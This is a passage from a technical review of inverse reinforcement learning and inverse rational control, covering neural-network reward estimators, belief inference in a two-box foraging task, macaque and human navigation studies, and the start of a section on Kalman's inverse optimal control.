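Oğuz and Bray (2026) wanted to use a neural network as the reward function in *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. The two-step shortcut does not work here, because V splits into reusable parts only when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. With a neural network, even a two-step estimator has to solve a large system of equations after every adjustment.

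Their solution uses the fact that the value of a fixed policy is the reward in each state multiplied by the discounted number of future visits to it. The visits depend on the policy and the dynamics but not on the reward. Oğuz and Bray take the Hotz–Miller equation for every state, combine them into random weighted sums, and compute the visits that each sum requires. They need slightly more sums than the network has parameters, and they compute the visits only once. Training then finds the network that comes closest to satisfying all the sums. The time between adjustments fell from hours to seconds. Starting the search from 1,000 different points took only 7.7 times as long as starting from one.

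Khwaja and Srivastava (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation*, sped up a different version of the two-step method that estimates values by simulating the agent's future many times. The older version simulates a long path and updates only the value of the state where the path began. Their method updates the value of every state along the path, using the latest estimate for the next state. This is temporal-difference learning, a standard technique for training agents by trial and error. In tests on simulated agents with known parameters, including a machine-replacement problem like Zurcher's, their method ran 6 to 14 times faster with about 5.77 million states. The speedup grew to 70 times as the discount factor approached 1.

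Both methods need the transition probabilities, but model-free estimators learn directly from the recorded transitions. Rawat and Rust describe one by Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt (2025), which uses temporal differences to estimate the quantities that the two-step method needs, then corrects the final estimate for errors in them. It is less precise than the nested algorithm when the observer knows the correct form of the dynamics, but it avoids errors from assuming the wrong form. Another, GLADIUS (2025), trains one neural network to estimate Q and a second to estimate the expected value of the next state. The estimated reward is the first network's output minus γ times the second's.

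*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* trains a standard classifier to predict the agent's action from the state, which gives the policy. Standard regression then estimates the action values, from which the reward follows by subtraction. Like GLADIUS, the method requires the observer to fix some rewards in advance. Earlier methods of this kind usually fix the reward of one particular action, and they do badly when the agent seldom takes it. This method can instead fix an average reward across actions, and in experiments it stayed accurate as the number of actions grew.

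These tools can handle states that Rust could not have put into bins. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang of people reading serialised fiction, in which the state includes the text of the chapters. Nobody could write down the probability of the next chapter given the current one, so Lee, Sudhir and Wang used a model-free method. They fixed the reward for giving up on a story at zero and estimated what readers gain from continuing. From these estimates they worked out that a publisher would do better to charge for the most engaging episodes and give the weaker ones away.

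Model-free estimators still assume that the manager's expectations match the recorded transitions, so they cannot detect a manager who is wrong about how fast engines wear out. A forecast for new conditions, such as longer bus routes, also needs a model of how mileage would accumulate.

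## Foraging at two boxes: inferring beliefs and costs together

Rust took Zurcher's expectations about mileage from the mileage records, so he had only the costs left to infer. In inverse rational control, the observer also infers the agent's assumptions about the world. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) first tried this in *Inverse POMDP* (partially observable Markov decision process), on a simulated animal looking for food in two boxes. They later added coloured cues to the boxes and renamed the paper *Inverse Rational Control*.

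### The task

At each time step, food appears in an empty box with probability p and disappears from a full one with probability q. The agent stands at one of the boxes or midway between them. It can wait, walk one step, or press the button on the box beside it, which releases any food inside. Food is worth 1, pressing the button costs 0.3 and walking one step costs 0.2, so crossing from one box to the other costs 0.4. Waiting at the midpoint earns 0.05, which Wu and colleagues liken to grooming. They included this reward to encourage the agent to stop and think.

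The agent cannot see into the boxes. In the later version, each box shows a colour that is an unreliable hint about whether there is food inside. The agent understands how the boxes work but overestimates how often food appears. The probability of food appearing at each step is 0.15 in one box and 0.10 in the other, but the agent believes these probabilities are 0.20 and 0.15.

### From hidden food to beliefs

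A policy that says "press when there is food" is no use to an agent that cannot see the food. It can act only on its belief b, the probability it assigns to food being in a given box. If it waits one step, its belief before looking at the colour becomes

b⁻ = p(1 − b) + (1 − q)b = p + (1 − p − q)b

Food may have arrived in an empty box, or may have stayed in a full one. The agent then sees a colour k and applies Bayes' rule:

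b′ = O(k | food) b⁻ / [O(k | food) b⁻ + O(k | empty)(1 − b⁻)]

A press resets the belief to zero, because the box is now empty whether or not the press released any food. Without cues, the belief then rises towards p/(p + q), quickly at first and then more slowly.

The agent uses its own rates in these formulas, so its beliefs are wrong in a predictable way. If we ignore disappearance, the better box contains food with probability 0.39 three steps after a press, but the agent believes the probability is 0.49. If the agent then sees a colour that is twice as common on full boxes as on empty ones, the correct probability rises to 0.56 and the agent's belief rises to 0.66. The agent interprets the colour correctly, but its belief is still too high because it started too high.

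The next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the new observation, so the agent doesn't need to remember anything else about the past. This turns the hidden-state problem into an ordinary Markov decision process, in which a state consists of the agent's location, whether it has just received food, and one belief for each box. The Bellman equation applies as before, and the expected immediate reward for a press is b − 0.3. In the solution Wu and colleagues computed, an agent at the midpoint stays there while both beliefs are low. When either belief is high enough, it walks to the box with the higher one.

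A belief can take any value between 0 and 1, but the standard algorithms work on a finite set of states. Wu and colleagues therefore divided each belief's range into bins. Ten bins per box would give 100 pairs of beliefs at each of the three locations, and a third box would multiply that number by ten. They argue that bins are also realistic, since an animal probably can't tell 70% confidence from 80%.

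Grouping beliefs into bins makes their updates slightly random. The formula moves each exact belief to one new value, but two beliefs in the same bin can move to different bins. So Wu and colleagues gave each move between bins a probability, and also added some diffusion between neighbouring bins. Even an observer who knew the agent's parameters and saw everything it saw would therefore be a little unsure what it believed.

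### How a rational agent can earn less than it could

Cashin-Garbutt (2021), in *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*, interviewed Xaq Pitkow, one of the method's inventors, who defines rational behaviour as "optimal but for the wrong model". A simplified version of the task shows what this costs the agent. Suppose that there is only the better box, that food never disappears from it, and that there are no cues. The agent presses every n steps, and its average gain per step is

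[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − 0.3] / n

At the true rate of 0.15, pressing every 7 steps is best and earns 0.054 per step. The agent believes the rate is 0.20. Pressing every 5 steps is best according to its own model, so it does that and expects to earn 0.074 per step. It actually earns 0.051, about 5% less than it could have.

An observer who assumed that the agent knew the true rate would explain the early presses by a low cost, between 0.16 and 0.22 instead of 0.3. If the only data are the intervals between presses, both explanations fit perfectly. This is one case of a general trade-off between beliefs and rewards. The full task gives the observer more data, because the agent also reacts to colours and decides when a walk is worthwhile.

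The simulated agent never corrects its mistake, although it has the evidence to do so. In the simplified task, it expects to find food on 67% of its presses but finds it on 56%. A real animal might notice the difference after about a hundred presses.

### Expectation-maximisation

The observer has a record of the agent's actions and of what it saw (its locations, the food it received and the colours), but not of its beliefs. To compute the likelihood of θ, the observer would therefore have to add up the probabilities of every possible sequence of beliefs. With 100 possible pairs of beliefs at each of 5,000 time steps, there are 10 to the power of 10,000 such sequences.

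Expectation-maximisation is a standard method for data with a missing part, and it avoids the list. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose trial parameters θ, and solve the belief problem to find the agent's policy.
2. Compute how probable each belief was at each time step, given the whole record (the expectation step).
3. Adjust θ to make the record more probable, averaging over the beliefs from step 2 (the maximisation step).
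4. Repeat from step 2 with the new θ until the likelihood stops rising.

Step 2 uses later actions as well as earlier ones. If the agent sets off for the second box, it probably believed just beforehand that the box contained food. The algorithm makes one pass forwards through the record and one pass backwards, then combines the two to give the observer's probability distribution over the agent's own probabilities.

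Step 3 increases the quantity

F(θ) = Σₜ E[log P_θ(bₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁ | bₜ, oₜ, aₜ)] + Σₜ E[log π_θ(aₜ | bₜ, oₜ)]

plus a term for the first belief. E is the average over the beliefs from step 2. The first sum depends only on what the agent assumes about the boxes. The second depends on those assumptions and also on the costs and rewards, since both affect the agent's choices.

No formula gives the best θ directly, so Wu and colleagues followed the gradient uphill. A strictly optimal policy has no useful gradient. If the cost of pressing rises slightly, the policy usually stays the same, and at certain values it suddenly switches to another action. With softmax choice, the probabilities change smoothly, and the gradient of each one is

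∂ log π(a | b)/∂θ = (1/τ) [∂Q(b, a)/∂θ − Σₐ′ π(a′ | b) ∂Q(b, a′)/∂θ]

A change in θ makes an action more probable if it raises that action's value more than it raises the actions' values on average. For example, a higher pressing cost lowers the value of pressing more than it lowers the value of waiting. Each press in the record therefore pushes the estimated cost down, and each wait when the agent could have pressed pushes it up.

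The gradient of Q comes from the Bellman equation for the softmax policy:

Q(b, a) = Σ_b′ P(b′ | b, a) [R(b, a, b′) + γ Σₐ′ π(a′ | b′) Q(b′, a′)]

Differentiating both sides of the equation gives a set of linear equations, which a computer can solve exactly. The original equation averages over the agent's future actions, rather than taking a soft maximum as Rust's does, because this agent's lapses bring it no benefit.

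### How well the method recovered the parameters

Wu and colleagues simulated 5,000 time steps of an agent with a temperature of 0.2 and tried to recover its parameters. In the first version of the study, without coloured cues, they printed every estimate:

| | Agent's value | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appearance rate, box 1 | 0.10 | 0.1225 |
| Appearance rate, box 2 | 0.10 | 0.1256 |
| Disappearance rate, box 1 | 0.01 | 0.0077 |
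| Disappearance rate, box 2 | 0.01 | 0.0124 |
| Reward for waiting at the midpoint | 0.05 | 0.0360 |
| Cost of a travel step | 0.20 | 0.2080 |
| Cost of a press | 0.30 | 0.4424 |

The estimated travel cost is accurate to within 4%, but the estimated appearance rates are about 25% too high and the estimated cost of a press is 47% too high. Wu and colleagues attribute the errors to limited data and expect them to shrink with a longer record. The table comes from one simulated record, which they call typical, so it doesn't show how much the estimates vary between records.

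Two of the errors largely cancel out, because an agent that expects food to appear quickly presses sooner and one that dislikes pressing waits longer. The one-box calculation, now including disappearance, shows roughly how closely they balance. With its true values, the simulated agent would press every 10 steps, and with the values estimated for box 1, it would press every 11. Combining the estimated rates with the true cost would give 8 steps, and combining the true rates with the estimated cost would give 14.

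Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in the version with cues, where higher appearance rates and lower disappearance rates went together with a higher cost of pressing. The agent in that version overestimates both appearance rates by 0.05. If the observer's estimates were off by as much as in the table, the error would be about half the size of the agent's mistake, which the observer is trying to detect.

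The method did better at reproducing the agent's behaviour and beliefs. When Wu and colleagues simulated a second agent with the estimated parameters, it chose each action about as often as the original, spent similar amounts of time at each location, and left similar gaps between presses. The inferred beliefs were also strongly correlated with the true ones, which is not very surprising because under every plausible θ the belief drops to zero after a press and then rises. The method may be good enough for a neuroscientist who wants to know when an animal's confidence is high, but measuring how much the animal dislikes pressing would require more data, or a task that varies the cost of pressing separately.

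The same method can test for an animal's mistakes about how the task works, as long as the observer includes them in the model class. Wu and colleagues give the example of an animal that superstitiously believes two independent boxes are linked.

### Looking for the beliefs inside a neural network

The 2018 study could check the inferred beliefs only against those of a simulated agent that explicitly computed them. In *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2020) extended the test to an artificial neural network, which has no explicit beliefs but whose activity can be recorded completely. According to the code their laboratory released, XaqLab's *IRC_TwoSiteForaging*, they trained the network to imitate many simulated rational agents, each solving a different version of the two-box task with coloured cues. They then ran the network on a new version and applied inverse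 rational control to its behaviour, as they would to an animal's.

Wu, Kwon and colleagues used behaviour to infer an internal model, a reward function and a belief for every moment. They then compared these beliefs with the network's activity in three ways. Encoding describes how the activity represents the beliefs. Recoding describes how that representation changes from one moment to the next, which should follow the belief update. Decoding describes how the represented beliefs lead to actions. They report that the method recovered the internal model and rewards, and that the activity contained the expected belief dynamics.

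Encoding alone would be weak evidence, because the inferred belief rises with the time since the last press, so any activity that builds up between presses would correlate with it. Recoding is a stricter test because it also requires the represented belief to change by the right amount when a colour changes.

The network was a favourable case because it had learned by copying rational agents, so it was likely to behave like a member of the model class. An animal has no such agents to copy. It also does not need to compute beliefs to do well, since *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* reports that explicit beliefs are not necessary for optimal performance in tasks with hidden states. Beliefs could still be useful to an animal with several goals, because it could use the same beliefs about a place to find water as well as food.

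### Macaques at the boxes

In *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques*, Shahidi, Franch and colleagues (2024) put two food boxes 120 cm apart in a cage and let two monkeys move freely between them. They recorded wirelessly from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in memory and preparing actions. Food became available after a random delay, averaging between 10 and 30 seconds depending on the box, and stayed until the monkey pressed the box's button. There were no coloured cues, so the chance of food depended only on the box's rate and the time since the last press.

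The monkeys behaved as if they knew that waiting helps. After an unrewarded press, they waited longer before the next press than after a rewarded one. The difference was 10% if they had waited 3–5 seconds before the unrewarded press, but 42% if they had waited more than 8 seconds. They were also more likely to switch to the other box after a long unrewarded wait. After a reward, they switched less than 2% of the time.

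The simulated agent from 2018 would not behave like this. Its belief returns to zero after every press, rewarded or not, so the outcome of a press should not affect its next move. The monkeys had good reason to care about the outcome, because the delays at the boxes sometimes changed without warning and a long unrewarded wait could mean that a box had become slower. To represent such monkeys, the model class would have to include agents with beliefs about the rates as well as about the food.

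The brain recordings fit the idea that the monkeys were tracking these quantities. Shahidi and colleagues recorded 1,323 single neurons or small groups of neurons. Just before a press, the activity of about 35% of them correlated with how long the monkey had waited. The activity of 23% correlated with the current box's share of recent rewards. The researchers estimated both quantities from the activity, and these estimates were better than the true values at predicting whether the monkey would stay or switch. This makes sense if the monkey acts on its own impression of the waiting time, which may differ from the actual time. But the result does not yet test inverse rational control, because the researchers chose the two quantities themselves and did not infer them by fitting a rational agent.

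Alefantis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct policy identification via model-based belief update*, computed a monkey's beliefs in a task with three boxes and noisy colour cues. They used a task simulator instead of writing out the dynamics by hand. Their algorithm draws many possible states from the current belief, runs the simulator on each, and gives more weight to the results that match what the monkey saw next. The computed belief for each box behaved much like a timer, which ran faster for better boxes. They had to assume that the monkey understood the task correctly, whereas inverse rational control is supposed to infer how the monkey understands it.

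Researchers first applied the full method to real data from a different task. In *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, Chen (2022) used it to analyse monkeys steering towards a target with a joystick, which requires the continuous version by Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues (2020).

### Would a simpler rule explain the choices?

In many experiments, animals divide their choices among options roughly in proportion to the rewards they get from each, a pattern called the matching law. Shahidi and colleagues simulated two agents to test whether matching can be used to infer an agent's strategy. The first switches boxes after a certain number of unrewarded presses, with some random variation in the number. It doesn't know the reward rates or the benefits of waiting. The second knows the exact probability of food in both boxes and switches when the other box is better by more than the cost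 of the walk. Both agents came close to matching. The simple one slightly undermatched, as animals of various species do, and the informed one slightly overmatched.

How often a monkey visits each box is therefore poor evidence that it plans with beliefs. The timing of its presses is more informative, because a rule that only counts failures does not explain why a failure matters more after a long wait. But a rule that weights each failure according to the length of the wait would produce much the same pattern, and it requires only a sense of time, not Bayes' rule or the Bellman equation.

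Alefantis, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Structure of Reward Availability and Sensory Uncertainty Modulate Allocation Dynamics*, compared two kinds of delay in a hexagonal arena with three boxes. In the first, food was equally likely to appear at any moment, as in the earlier experiments. All three monkeys pressed more at the better boxes, but two of them relied heavily on the colour cue. For one of these two, the correlation between a box's quality and its share of presses was 0.20 with an unreliable cue and 0.72 with a reliable one. Pressing too early wastes little time under this schedule, because the expected wait for food is no longer afterwards. The researchers consider the behaviour consistent with simply keeping a running estimate of each box's reward rate.

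In the second version, the delays clustered around their average and an early press restarted the wait. One monkey did this version, and its typical gap between presses at the fastest box rose from 1.3 to 10.5 seconds. A monkey can't work out when to press from a running reward rate alone, so it must also have kept track of time or followed the cue. The cue also changed, from showing the probability of food to showing how far the current delay had progressed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the timing from that of the cue.

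The short gaps in the first version also show how hard it would be to infer costs from these data. The fastest box took 7 seconds on average to produce food, so a press after 1.3 seconds had a 17% chance of success. If each press had a cost of 0.3 of a reward, as in the simulation, pressing that soon would not have been worthwhile. Either pressing has a much lower cost for a macaque, or the monkeys were too optimistic about getting food.

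Some evidence against simple rules comes from another species. *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem with Bayesian Updating* reports that simple heuristics could not explain when mice left a depleting food patch. The best account combined Bayesian estimates of the environment with the marginal value theorem, an ecological rule that an animal should leave a patch when the yield there falls below the average elsewhere.

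An observer can also describe the behaviour without assuming any goal. In *Belief dynamics extraction*, Kumar, Wu and colleagues (2019) fitted a model without rewards or costs, in which the animal moves between unnamed internal states that affect its actions. For a simulated near-optimal agent, these states corresponded to the agent's beliefs. For a macaque at two boxes, some of the states looked like periods of waiting for an expected reward. The researchers had to interpret the states afterwards, and such a model can't predict what the monkey would do if the walk became longer.

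Pitkow told Cashin-Garbutt that even if the brain were only "a big bag of tricks", one could still ask why it has these tricks and how it chooses among them. Those are fair questions, but they leave open whether a given monkey is planning or following a rule. To find out, researchers would have to fit both kinds of model to the same presses and see which better predicts new ones. None of these macaque studies does this for a belief-based planner, and the 2026 paper leaves fitting POMDPs to future work.

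## Steering to a vanished target: inference for continuous movement

In the two-box task, an animal could only wait, walk or press, but in steering, speed and direction can take any value. Neuroscientists study steering with a virtual-reality task called "catching fireflies", in which a target flashes briefly and the agent has to steer to where it was.

In the macaque version described in *Coding of latent variables in sensory, parietal, and frontal cortices*, the target appeared for 300 milliseconds, between 1 and 4 metres away and up to 40 degrees to either side. The monkey steered with a joystick and received juice if it stopped close enough. Small triangles covered the virtual ground, and their motion across the screen, called optic flow, showed how fast the monkey was moving and turning. Each triangle vanished after 250 milliseconds, so none could serve as a landmark. The monkey therefore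 had to estimate its position by adding up its own movements. In one session, a line fitted to stopping distance against target distance had a slope of 0.90, so the monkey tended to stop a little short. Target distance explained only 55% of the variation in stopping distance.

Monkeys do more than push the joystick for a memorised time. In *Sensory Evidence Accumulation Using Optic Flow in a Naturalistic Navigation Task*, experimenters doubled the joystick's gain (the speed a given push produces). The monkeys' average travel time fell from 1.66 to 1.31 seconds, and people's fell from 5.89 to 4.48 seconds. Besides watching the optic flow, the subjects may have predicted their movement from their hand movements, so a model of the agent should allow for both.

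### Why the nested loop is too slow

Zurcher's problem had only 90 states, so Rust could solve it again for every trial θ. Here the state has five continuous parts: two coordinates of position, the heading, the forward speed and the turning speed. Even a simple bell-shaped belief about them takes 20 numbers to describe, namely five averages, five variances and ten covariances. With ten bins for each number, there would be 10²⁰ beliefs. Solving the Bellman equation also requires finding the best action for each belief, and the observer cannot list every combination of forward and turning speed.

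Reinforcement learning can find a good policy without bins by training a neural network through trial and error. But ordinary training produces a policy for only one θ, so searching a thousand values of θ would need a thousand training runs. Rawat and Rust describe the same obstacle in control engineering, where it led researchers to use local approximations of the problem.

### One network for the whole family

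Daptardar and colleagues separated the two loops in 2019, and Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues developed the method further in 2020. They train one network whose policy, π(a | b; θ), takes θ as an input alongside the belief b. The network learns how every agent in the model class would steer, and the search over θ comes afterwards. Training uses two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their value:

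1. Draw a random θ and start an episode in a simulated world with those parameters.
2. Give the actor the current belief and θ. It returns a forward and a turning speed.
3. Simulate the movement, the reward and a noisy sensation, and update the belief.
4. Adjust the critic's estimate of Q(b, a; θ) towards the reward just received plus γ times its estimate for the next step.
5. Adjust the actor so that its chosen action has a higher value according to the critic.
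6. Continue with a new θ in each episode until both networks have settled.

The actor learns to output the best action directly, which avoids searching through every possible one. The networks can be small; those used in 2019 had three layers of 64 units.

During training, each agent's world works exactly as the agent assumes, so it learns to act optimally there. In an experiment, the real world has parameters φ, which the observer knows, while the agent assumes θ. A mistaken agent is therefore a member of the trained family placed in a world where φ differs from θ, so it doesn't have to be trained to make mistakes.

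To fit an agent, the observer freezes the networks and adjusts θ to make the recorded actions more probable. Since θ is an input to the actor, standard software can compute how a small change in θ would alter the actions. The same networks can be used for every animal and session, as long as the search stays within the range of θ used in training.

### The agent's belief update

After the flash, the agent has to track its position relative to a target it can no longer see. Both versions of the method assume that it does this with an extended Kalman filter, which keeps a best guess m and a table P of variances and covariances. Each step has two parts. The agent first predicts the effect of its own action:

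m⁻ = f(m, a)

P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + N

It then corrects the prediction using the sensation o:

K = P⁻ Hᵀ (H P⁻ Hᵀ + V)⁻¹

m′ = m⁻ + K [o − h(m⁻)]

P′ = (I − K H) P⁻

Here f is the agent's assumption about how actions change the state, and h gives the sensation it expects in each state. N and V are the amounts of noise it assumes in its movements and its senses. F and H contain the slopes of f and h at the current best guess, and I is the identity matrix. The Kalman gain K determines how far the agent moves its prediction towards what it senses.

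In an example with forward speed alone, an agent believes that a full push gives 2.0 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but the true speed is 1.6. It reads its speed from the optic flow with a standard deviation of 0.4. For a single quantity, K is the variance of the prediction divided by the sum of the two variances, which here is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.16) = 0.2. The agent therefore lowers its estimate only from 2.0 to 1.92. If it does the same at every step on the way to a target 4 metres away, it will on average stop at 3.33 metres, believing that it has arrived. With the two standard deviations swapped, K is 0.8, the estimate is 1.68, and the agent stops at 3.81 metres.

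Optic flow gives information about speed but not position, so the agent becomes less and less sure where it is. In the simplest version that Daptardar and colleagues tested, the agent moves along a line and receives no sensory input. Its positional variance grows by σ₀² at each step, so an agent that starts certain of its position has a standard deviation of 3σ₀ after nine steps. This uncertainty affects when the agent should stop, because the expected reward depends on how likely the target is to be within reach.

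The filter is called "extended" because it handles steering, which is not linear, by replacing curves with straight lines near the current best guess. If the agent's heading is wrong by 10 degrees, after 4 metres the agent is 69.5 centimetres to one side and 6 centimetres short of where it thinks it is. The straight-line approximation gives 69.8 centimetres and no shortfall. Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues also tried particle filters, which can represent beliefs of any shape, and found the simpler extended filter adequate for this task.

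### Sensations that nobody recorded

The observer records the agent's path and joystick movements but can't record what the agent sensed, because part of the noise arises inside the agent's nervous system. If the flow looks faster than it is on one trial, the agent thinks it has arrived and stops early. To an observer who knows only the path, the early stop looks like an unexplained mistake.

In 2019 Daptardar and colleagues replaced the agent's unknown sensations with a single guess, the most likely sensation given the true state. With ordinary symmetric noise, this amounts to assuming that the agent's senses were accurate on every trial, which leaves early stops like this one unexplained. The 2020 version averages over many possible sensations. It uses Monte Carlo expectation-maximisation, which is the algorithm used for the two boxes with random samples in place of the exact average. Using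 the current θ, the observer draws 50 sequences of sensations and beliefs that the agent could have had, given its recorded path and actions. The observer then looks for a θ that makes the actions and the sampled sensations together more probable, draws new samples using that θ, and repeats.

For one sample, the log probability of everything that happened is a starting term plus

Σₜ [log P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁; φ) + log O(oₜ | sₜ; θ) + log P(bₜ | bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ; θ) + log π(aₜ | bₜ; θ)]

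The first term describes how the world moved, which depends on the true parameters φ and not on what the agent assumed. The third describes the belief update. The Kalman filter turns a given sensation into exactly one new belief, so Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues treat this term as constant once they have sampled the beliefs. Two terms remain:

θ̂ = argmax Σₗ Σₜ [log O(oₜ⁽ˡ⁾ | sₜ; θ) + log π(aₜ | bₜ⁽ˡ⁾; θ)]

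where l numbers the samples. The first remaining term measures how well the assumed sensory noise fits the sampled sensations, and the second measures how well the policy explains the actions. The agent's assumptions about its own movement still matter, because they are inputs to the policy and also determine which beliefs the observer samples in the next round.

### Recovering the parameters of simulated agents

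Daptardar and colleagues tested their version on simulated agents moving along a line and over a plane. On the plane, they inferred the gains for forward movement and turning, and the noise in the agent's position. They computed 95% confidence intervals from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. If the peak is sharp, a small change in θ makes the actions much less probable, so the interval is narrow. On the line, the true values nearly always lay within the intervals, and recovery on the plane was similarly good. The inferred beliefs closely followed the agents' actual beliefs.

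The intervals may be slightly too narrow. The printed formula takes the square root of the whole inverse curvature matrix before reading off each parameter's diagonal entry, which is correct only if the parameters' errors are uncorrelated. For two equally uncertain parameters whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, the intervals would be about 15% too narrow.

For the 2020 test, Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues used 500 trajectories of about 5 to 15 time steps each, and the estimates again closely matched the true parameters. The total of roughly 2,500 to 7,500 steps is similar to the 5,000 from which Wu and colleagues overestimated the cost of a press by 47%. One likely reason for the better result is that the fireflies appeared at many distances and angles, which makes the parameters easier to tell apart, as the second map did for the cafés.

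Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues also compared likelihood surfaces for 10, 100 and 500 trajectories. With fewer trajectories, the surface was rougher and its peak lay further from the true parameters. The errors in the two gains shrank roughly with the square root of the number of trajectories, so halving the errors takes about four times as many trajectories. The researchers consider 500 a reasonable number, since subjects repeat the task hundreds of times.

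These tests are easier to pass than they look. In the 2019 study, the simulated agents used the same trained policy as the observer. If training had stopped too early and left that policy far from optimal, the agents and the observer would have shared the flaw, and the method could still have recovered the agents' parameters. The 2020 paper also used only simulated agents, and it didn't compare the method with any other, on the grounds that no other algorithm could solve the problem.

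Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a fixed list of parameters biases the result. A longer list would reduce the bias but make training harder and the answer harder to interpret. Some tasks produce beliefs that a bell curve cannot approximate, such as a belief that the target is in one of two separate places, and the updates to those beliefs may be hard to compute. They also caution that finding the best fit within a model class does not show that a real animal belongs to that class.

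The method also requires a record of the agent's actions, which the joystick provides in the firefly task. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, point out that this requirement is often unrealistic, because the control signals may be muscle activations that nobody has measured. Their alternative uses a linear approximation of the dynamics around the recorded path and tracks the agent's probable beliefs without the actions. They tested it on a simulated navigation task in which the agent kept receiving noisy information about the target. The median error in the parameters was 31%, compared with 199% for a method that did not model the agent's uncertainty.

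### Stopping short: a wrong belief or a cost?

An agent that stops short of the firefly may have overestimated its own speed, or it may be saving effort. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, studied this ambiguity in simpler tasks with one action per trial, such as throwing a bean bag at a target. They also trained a network that takes θ as an input. Training took 10 minutes, and drawing 20,000 plausible values of θ from 60 trials then took 10 seconds. Such a sample shows which combinations of parameters fit the data, as well as which fits best.

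In their simulations, an agent could undershoot because it expected targets to be near or because it considered overshooting worse than undershooting. A range of combinations of the two fitted the data about equally well. Varying the target's visibility helped separate them, because expectations matter more when the target is hard to see, whereas a dislike of overshooting does not change what the agent believes about the target. The researchers compared 90 simulated trials at one level of visibility with 45 at each of two levels, this time for an agent with a cost of effort. Using two levels gave much better estimates of both the expectation and the cost.

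Real data showed the same problem. One person throwing bean bags overshot near targets and undershot far ones. The fitted model accounted for this with an expected distance close to the true average of 2.15 metres. But for another person, who had to push with a given force, the inferred expectation varied greatly with the cost function the researchers assumed.

A similar design could work for the firefly task. If the flow became clear enough to reduce the standard deviation from 0.4 to 0.1, the agent that assumed 2.0 metres per second would stop, on average, at 3.81 metres instead of 3.33. An agent that stopped at the near edge of the reward zone to save effort would have no reason to go further.

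A model that leaves out the agent's beliefs can also infer a preference the agent doesn't have. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues simulated an agent that could judge its position well only near a light, so it walked to the light before going to its target. Their method correctly attributed the detour to poor vision in the dark, while the method without beliefs inferred that the agent liked being in that part of the room.

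### Monkeys and people

In the 2022 conference abstract on monkeys, Chen reported from the fitted model that the monkey changed how much weight it gave to its senses when the controls behaved unexpectedly, and that it valued targets straight ahead more than targets to the side. The first finding corresponds to a change in the Kalman gain. The second is more open to doubt, because a high penalty for turning, or uncertainty about turning, could also make side targets less attractive. The abstract gives no estimates or intervals to show how well the data separate these possibilities.

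Macaques also adapt to new controls immediately, according to *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*. One fixed θ cannot describe an animal whose assumptions change during the recording. Daptardar and colleagues suggest treating θ as a slowly changing variable that the agent has beliefs about. The observer would then infer how the agent expects θ to change.

People do not adapt completely to changes in how a vehicle responds to its controls. *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration* (Stavropoulos, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2022) varied how sluggishly a simulated vehicle responded, from ordinary driving to something like driving on ice. Participants saw optic flow, felt a platform move in the dark, or had both, and got no feedback on their accuracy. On average, they stopped at 88% of the target distance with optic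 flow alone and 76% with the platform alone. In all conditions, they travelled further when the controls were more sluggish.

The researchers attributed this to a wrong belief about the controls. In their model, each person combines a fixed expectation about sluggishness with evidence from the current trial. The fitted averages correspond to a weight of about 49% on the expectation when optic flow was available and 92% with the platform alone. When the researchers recomputed each path using the sluggishness the person supposedly believed in, the stopping points no longer depended on the true sluggishness. This is partly because they chose the parameters to keep the errors in these stopping points small. But that choice did not guarantee the result, since a model in which people assumed the same sluggishness on every trial failed whenever optic flow was available.

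Stavropoulos and colleagues inferred beliefs but not rewards or costs. They assumed people were trying to stop where they believed the target was, apart from a constant tendency to stop short or go too far. Their model therefore cannot show whether people generally undershot because they held a mistaken belief or because they were saving effort.

Chen, Noel and colleagues (2024), in *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*, used the full method to infer both beliefs and costs in 14 autistic and 25 neurotypical people. The autistic participants took more curved paths and accelerated faster at first. The model had separate parameters for forward movement and turning, covering the gains, the noise in movement and sensation, the initial uncertainty and the cost of moving the joystick. The fitted models reproduced the behaviour of both groups.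 According to the estimates, autistic participants underestimated how fast they were turning and had lower costs of action. These estimates fit the behaviour, because someone who underestimates how fast they are turning will turn too far, and someone with a lower cost of action will push the joystick harder.

No single parameter clearly distinguished the groups, because the differences were small compared with the uncertainty in each person's estimates. The researchers could separate the groups better only by using all the parameters together in a support vector machine, which finds the combination that best separates two groups. The assumed gain for turning contributed most to the separation.

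Such a combination will separate any two groups to some extent. With groups of 14 and 25 people and ten parameters per person, the best linear combination would typically put the group averages more than one standard deviation apart even if both groups came from the same population. Chen and colleagues don't report testing the combination on people left out of the fit, and such a test would show how much of the separation is real.

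## Tracking and reaching: choosing between costs of human movement

The firefly studies tried to separate mistaken beliefs from the cost of effort in steering, a complicated movement. The same problem arises when people follow a moving dot with a cursor or reach to touch something. These movements are simple enough for researchers to fit several model classes to the same data and compare them. For tracking, they can do most of the calculations exactly, using mathematics that control engineers developed in the 1960s.

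### When is a controller optimal?

Engineers usually choose a cost first and then work out the controller that minimises it. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, reversed the problem and asked which costs, if any, would make a given controller the best one. He considered linear systems, where twice the push has twice the effect, and quadratic costs, where twice the error costs four times as much. In discrete time, such a problem has the form

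sₜ₊₁ = F sₜ + B aₜ + noise

J = Σₜ (sₜᵀ W sₜ + aₜᵀ C aₜ)

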